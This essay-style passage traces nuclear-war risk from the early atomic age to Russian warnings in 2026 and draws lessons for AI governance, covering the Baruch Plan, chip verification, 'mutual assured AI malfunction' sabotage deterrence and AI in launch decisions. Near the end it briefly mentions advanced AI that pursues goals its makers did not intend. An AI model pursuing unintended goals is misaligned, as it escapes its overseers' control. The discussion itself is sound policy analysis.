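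In autumn 2026 Russia accused NATO of planning a blockade. Capital FM's *Putin warns West that Russia is ready to use every weapon* reports that on 1 October President Vladimir Putin said a direct attack would immediately raise the question of using "all arms at the disposal of our country". It also reports him saying that Russia would answer a blockade with every means it had, including nuclear weapons. According to Yeni Şafak's *Putin warns Kaliningrad attack would trigger 'all weapons' response*, he denied making a nuclear threat and pointed out that a Foreign Ministry letter on the subject did not mention nuclear weapons. NATO's secretary general denied that the alliance's exercises threatened Russia. Putin's vagueness serves a purpose if NATO cannot tell which actions would be safe, but it also makes a mistake more likely.

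The Russian defence ministry has claimed that a NATO blockade of Kaliningrad might begin by early 2027. A senior NATO official, quoted in Adevărul's *Rusia invocă riscul unei blocade NATO în Kaliningrad*, said the alliance had not changed its assessment of the chance of a conventional Russian attack in the coming year, because most of Russia's army was tied down in Ukraine. This offers some reassurance about a planned invasion, but much less about the risk that someone mistakes a drone or ship for the start of one.

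### What the Doomsday Clock measures

The best-known summary of the danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced in 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who drew the first clock for the magazine's cover, chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked right to her. Eugene Rabinowitch later moved the hand himself, and a board of experts now sets it each year.

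| Year | Time to midnight | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | More contact between the two sides |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Breakdown of American–Soviet talks |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapse of arms control agreements |
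| 2026 | 85 seconds | Wars involving nuclear powers, and dangers from other technologies |

The Doomsday Clock's 2026 setting is four seconds closer to midnight than the 2025 setting and the closest so far. The board now considers climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence as well as nuclear danger. The Clock also stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban crisis, partly because the crisis ended before anyone reset it. The 2026 setting therefore doesn't show that nuclear war is more likely now than at any time since 1945.

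The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the Clock tracks no objective indicator of nuclear safety and exists to frighten people into acting. No formula connects seconds to warheads, crises or probabilities. The hand was twelve times as far from midnight in 1991 as it is now, but this does not mean the board thinks the danger has grown twelvefold. Because the Clock gives no probability, nobody can score it as a forecast. According to The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026), the Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, says the Clock assesses present conditions and does not predict the future.

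Both the Clock and the surveys measure opinion, but the experts in the 2024 survey gave a number, a threshold and a date, so people in 2045 can compare their forecast with what happened. The Clock is better evidence of whether informed people think things are getting better or worse. In 2026, most measurable trends in nuclear weapons support the board's pessimism.

### A danger that lasts and still has a peak

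The risk of nuclear war could have peaked decisively in the early nuclear age and still continue today. If the yearly risk was 5 per cent from 1945 until 1963 and has been 0.1 per cent since, those first eighteen years would have carried a 60 per cent chance of war. At the later rate, it would take about 920 years to reach the same chance. Someone who accepts these figures can agree that the danger never ended and still think that no later generation has faced a comparable risk.

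The likelihood of nuclear war plausibly peaked around the Cuban crisis, which was probably the closest the world has come to it. But the likelihood of war and its severity did not peak at the same time, so the risk to humanity's future could have been greater later, when war was less likely. Suppose that war had a 20 per cent chance of happening between 1945 and 1963, and that such a war would have had a 1 in 100 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. If the chance of war then fell to 5 per cent between 1963 and 1991, but much larger arsenals raised the chance that a war would cause permanent ruin to 1 in 20, the combined risk would be 0.2 per cent in the first period and 0.25 per cent in the second.

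Even if the risk of nuclear war peaked in the early nuclear age, the people alive then had only half the power that the decisive-generation claim gives them. A war in 1962 might have ruined the future, but avoiding it could not secure the future, because a government in 1983 or 2026 could still start one. Later generations are in the same position, even if they face less danger.

The people of the early 1960s have a stronger claim to be decisive if they caused the yearly risk to fall and it stayed low. They probably helped by putting missiles in hard-to-attack submarines, fitting coded locks to weapons in Europe and, in 1963, setting up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Much of this was likely to come sooner or later, as both governments had strong reasons to want weapons that were safer and harder to destroy. The measures also have to be maintained, and none of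 them binds China and the United States, or India and Pakistan, in a crisis. If the yearly risk rose to 1 per cent again, 1962 would be only the first of several peaks, and if it stayed there, war would become more likely than not within about seventy years.

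## What each reading implies for artificial intelligence

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often look to the early nuclear age for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that academics, heads of technology companies and the UN secretary-general have embraced the comparison. Many of these writers worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The lessons they can draw depend on whether the period was a false alarm, a danger that people escaped or one that never ended.

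Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, advises readers to treat the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. The circumstances differ, for example, in that governments at war built the bomb, while companies build most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the period is a single case and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore pay more attention to how people made decisions than to the outcome.

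### If the warnings were a false alarm

If eminent physicists wrongly told the world that it faced ruin, people have a reason to discount similar warnings from AI researchers. MacAskill's argument that people are bad at judging the importance of their own times also supports discounting these warnings.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI endangers humanity, and then hears experts warn that it does. If experts are five times as likely to warn when a danger is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 21 per cent. If the person concludes from the nuclear record that experts are only twice as likely to warn when a danger is real, it should rise to 9.5 per cent. Even if experts were equally likely to warn in either case, the estimate would stay at 5 per cent. A past false alarm can therefore be a reason to disregard a new warning, but it is not evidence that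 the new technology is safe.

The discount should also depend on which part of the nuclear claim failed. The atomic scientists were good at judging what physicists could build. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in a newspaper and thought of the chain reaction within days. Ord concludes that a prominent expert's dismissal of a technology is much weaker evidence than people might think. Forecasts of what governments would do with the bomb were much worse, so predictions about the politics of AI deserve a larger discount than predictions about its capabilities.

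The scientists' mistake about the stakes is more troubling for people who warn of extinction from AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the danger of a nuclear weapon is easier to see than that of an AI accident, because the accident risks are "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". If Russell could overrate the chance of extinction from a weapon that governments had already tested, people can easily do the same with AI systems that nobody has built. But experts of his time also missed a danger when they overlooked the soot.

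The claim that only a world authority could prevent ruin failed most clearly. A campaigner's claim that only one policy can save humanity from AI therefore deserves the most skepticism. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on lessons for superintelligence, suggests that a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

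One nuclear alarm was simply false. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and burn up the whole world. His colleagues immediately did the calculations and concluded that it could not happen. Ord praises them for checking but faults the process, because wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe. Twelve years later, American bomb designers had more time and better knowledge but still made a serious error in a similar calculation for the Bravo test. Ord recommends asking a separate team to repeat such work, and another to make the strongest case for stopping. Checking an alarm this way may take no more than a few weeks of calculation.

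Alarm about a rival can do harm. Many Allied scientists worked on the bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first, but Germany gave up its own attempt in 1942. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. In 1943, some of the foremost American scientists began planning how to poison an enemy with radioactive material because they wrongly feared that Germany might do it to the Allies. Ord discusses this case alongside competing AI developers, who may neglect safety in order to win. Some theorists had suggested that such teams take more risks when they know about each other's progress, but the poison project shows that ignorance of a rival can also lead people to take more risks.

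### What scientists can do alone

On the survived-turning-point reading, the danger was real, and the choices that helped people through it might work again. Szilard is the obvious model for a scientist who sees a danger early. In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with advanced AI, Katja Grace examined his efforts. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing bombs. He was much less successful at controlling what followed. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither kept it secret nor interested the military. His letter to Roosevelt, which Einstein signed in 1939, led to a government committee that apparently did little to speed up the later American project.

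Szilard persuaded several physicists to withhold results, including Enrico Fermi, who had found that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. But Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so Fermi's silence may have made no difference.

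The wider effort at secrecy largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to MIRI, several governments started nuclear programmes as a result. Ord calls the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any one group can release something, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If ten laboratories each had a 10 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish is

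1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

As a remedy, Ord suggests that the groups vote, as Szilard, Teller and Fermi did in New York in March 1939. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision. A vote works only if everyone who could publish takes part, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that knowledge of AI is much more widely held than nuclear secrets were.

Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had great foresight and some notable successes but did not obviously do good on balance. Soviet spies obtained much of their work, so the scientists also helped to start the arms race they feared. Hatz reports that Ord therefore rejects leaving AI safety research until just before powerful systems arrive. In Ord's view, even with the security of the wartime bomb project, key ideas would leak, and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for safety research.

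### What the failed Baruch Plan suggests

Zaidi and Dafoe examined the American and Soviet proposals of 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. Their most hopeful lesson is that governments may seriously consider ideas that would normally seem naive, if the technology is shocking enough and politics is already in upheaval. In 1946, for example, the United States officially proposed a plan under which it would eventually give up the bomb.

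But support for the plan was shallow. Baruch's team wanted a deal only if the United States did not have to compromise substantially, and many officials expected the country to keep its nuclear lead for years. The scientists spent much of 1946 campaigning over whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy at home, which left them less time to think about the international plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining assets, its secret technical progress and its unknown uranium reserves, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan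 would have needed radically different circumstances to succeed, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two sides of equal strength.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be. But Stafford and colleagues, whose study Hatz also reviews, find that a technology race is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. If both are right, governments may find it easiest to agree when they are evenly matched, which is also when the race is most dangerous.

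*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the Baruch Plan as a warning that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity. It cites the 1970s talks that produced the first limits on long-range missiles as proof that bitter rivals can still cooperate. Those talks were less ambitious than the Baruch Plan, since each side kept its weapons and control over them.

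### What inspectors could count

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea of one. Such a body could set safety standards, do research and check that developers kept to an agreement.

Most of the studies Hatz reviewed doubt that governments could simply copy the atomic agency, which has had trouble enforcing its own rules. AI also changes faster than international bodies usually act, and private companies develop most of it. Governments today disagree about the risks of AI, whereas those in 1945 had just seen Hiroshima. The hardest problem is deciding what inspectors would look for.

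| What an agreement might control | Where inspectors could find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Mines, reactors and enrichment plants | Civilian plants can also supply bombs |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers, then large data centres | Chips are not radioactive and have many ordinary uses |
| Trained models | Any computer that can store the file | Anyone who obtains a copy can make more |
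| Software and methods | Papers, code and people's heads | They spread easily and change quickly |

Chips are therefore the nearest equivalent to uranium. Developers need very large numbers of them to train the most powerful models, and few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think this makes chips easier to control than data or algorithms, but they also stress that the comparison has limits. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If someone steals or publishes the weights, controls on the chips used to train the model come too late. A country that steals the weights has the finished model, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium.

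Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. Nuclear arms control offers more than fifty years of experience and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Baker argues that the problems of verifying AI treaties could become as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have already solved, if treaties focus on hardware and governments start developing verification methods early. Even then, counting chips would show how much computing someone could do but not what they are using it for, which is the problem the Acheson–Lilienthal Report found with uranium plants.

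Some proposals combine controls with rewards. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, would have member states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict what they supply to countries that stay out. Critics object that a club of rich countries would deepen the world's inequalities, as people have long said of the nuclear powers.

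### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang instead proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project, at first by secretly spoiling the training of its models and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for such a lead.

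MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to act first, while its rival is still building. That resembles the proposals of the late 1940s to destroy the Soviet bomb programme before it succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe count the support for such a strike among their lessons for future technologies. They think it never happened partly because the Americans did not know where many of the Soviet plants were or how far the work had got.

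MAIM also requires states to monitor each other's progress toward superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they would struggle to do this well enough for the scheme to work. A government that misjudged how close its rival was might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also questioned the scheme in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of them later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

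*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Kennedy complained in 1962 that somebody never gets the word, and the paper identifies the same danger in MAIM. An attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war if the other side took it for the start of a larger attack. The paper also argues that an unrestrained AI race would raise the risk of nuclear war, but does not state whether that risk is greater than the risk from MAIM.

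Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. If that is true, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. This argument answers people who would prefer a world without such threats, but it doesn't help states see what their rivals are doing.

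RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They want to make AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, so that no state expects to win everything by being first. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. The two plans would be hard to combine, because MAIM needs each side's data centres to stay vulnerable and the RAND strategy tries to protect them.

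### If the danger never ended

On the continuing-risk reading, people should ask both how to survive the arrival of the first superintelligent system and what happens afterward. Bostrom treated the creation of superintelligence as a transition risk, but he also thought a well-designed system could help people deal with other dangers. If he is right, AI could be a more decisive turning point than the bomb, because success would last.

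Nuclear weapons offer a less encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a rough balance once each could strike back after any attack, because further weapons added little. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which better AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. If there is none, rivals might keep racing long after the first success, and each new developer would have to be as careful as the last. Small risks would add up, as yearly risks of nuclear war do.

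The value of slowing AI down also depends on which view is right. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a forum post, argues that a pause would probably make no long-term difference. It suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. If the danger lies mainly in the transition, a few extra years could still matter a great deal, provided people used them to make AI safer. If the danger is permanent, a delay only postpones it. A long delay could even do harm. *Against racing to AGI* mentions the argument that several years of stable deterrence might make advanced systems more likely to be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend.

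Permanent management would look more like the regulation of nuclear power stations than like a single treaty. Hatz finds this part of the research quite optimistic. Nuclear regulators require an operator to show that certain risks are below a set level, instead of waiting for someone else to prove that a plant is dangerous. Several authors want AI developers to meet the same standard, report accidents and near misses, and admit outside inspectors. Others would adapt nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident and often requires insurance. None of these rules would end the need for management, and governments can let even a well-tested arrangement lapse, as they did with New START in 2026.

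### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

AI could also change the nuclear danger itself by helping to detect attacks, advise leaders or launch missiles. The Soviet Union came close to automating launches in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. Once leaders had switched it on, it could check for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, it could allow a small crew in a bunker to order a launch.

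In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated retaliation system based on AI, because faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. Such a system would strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but it would also remove the kind of pause in which Petrov judged the 1983 alarm false. Engineers would find it hard to make the system reliable, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack for it to learn from.

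Some governments have so far promised to limit the role of artificial intelligence in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that people would remain involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision. Russia did not join either statement.

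The Chinese–American promise covers only the decision to launch, so a president could keep it while relying on an AI system to tell him that missiles are coming. Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because the system was new. An officer who had seen an AI system give the right answer for years might find it much harder to disagree with it.
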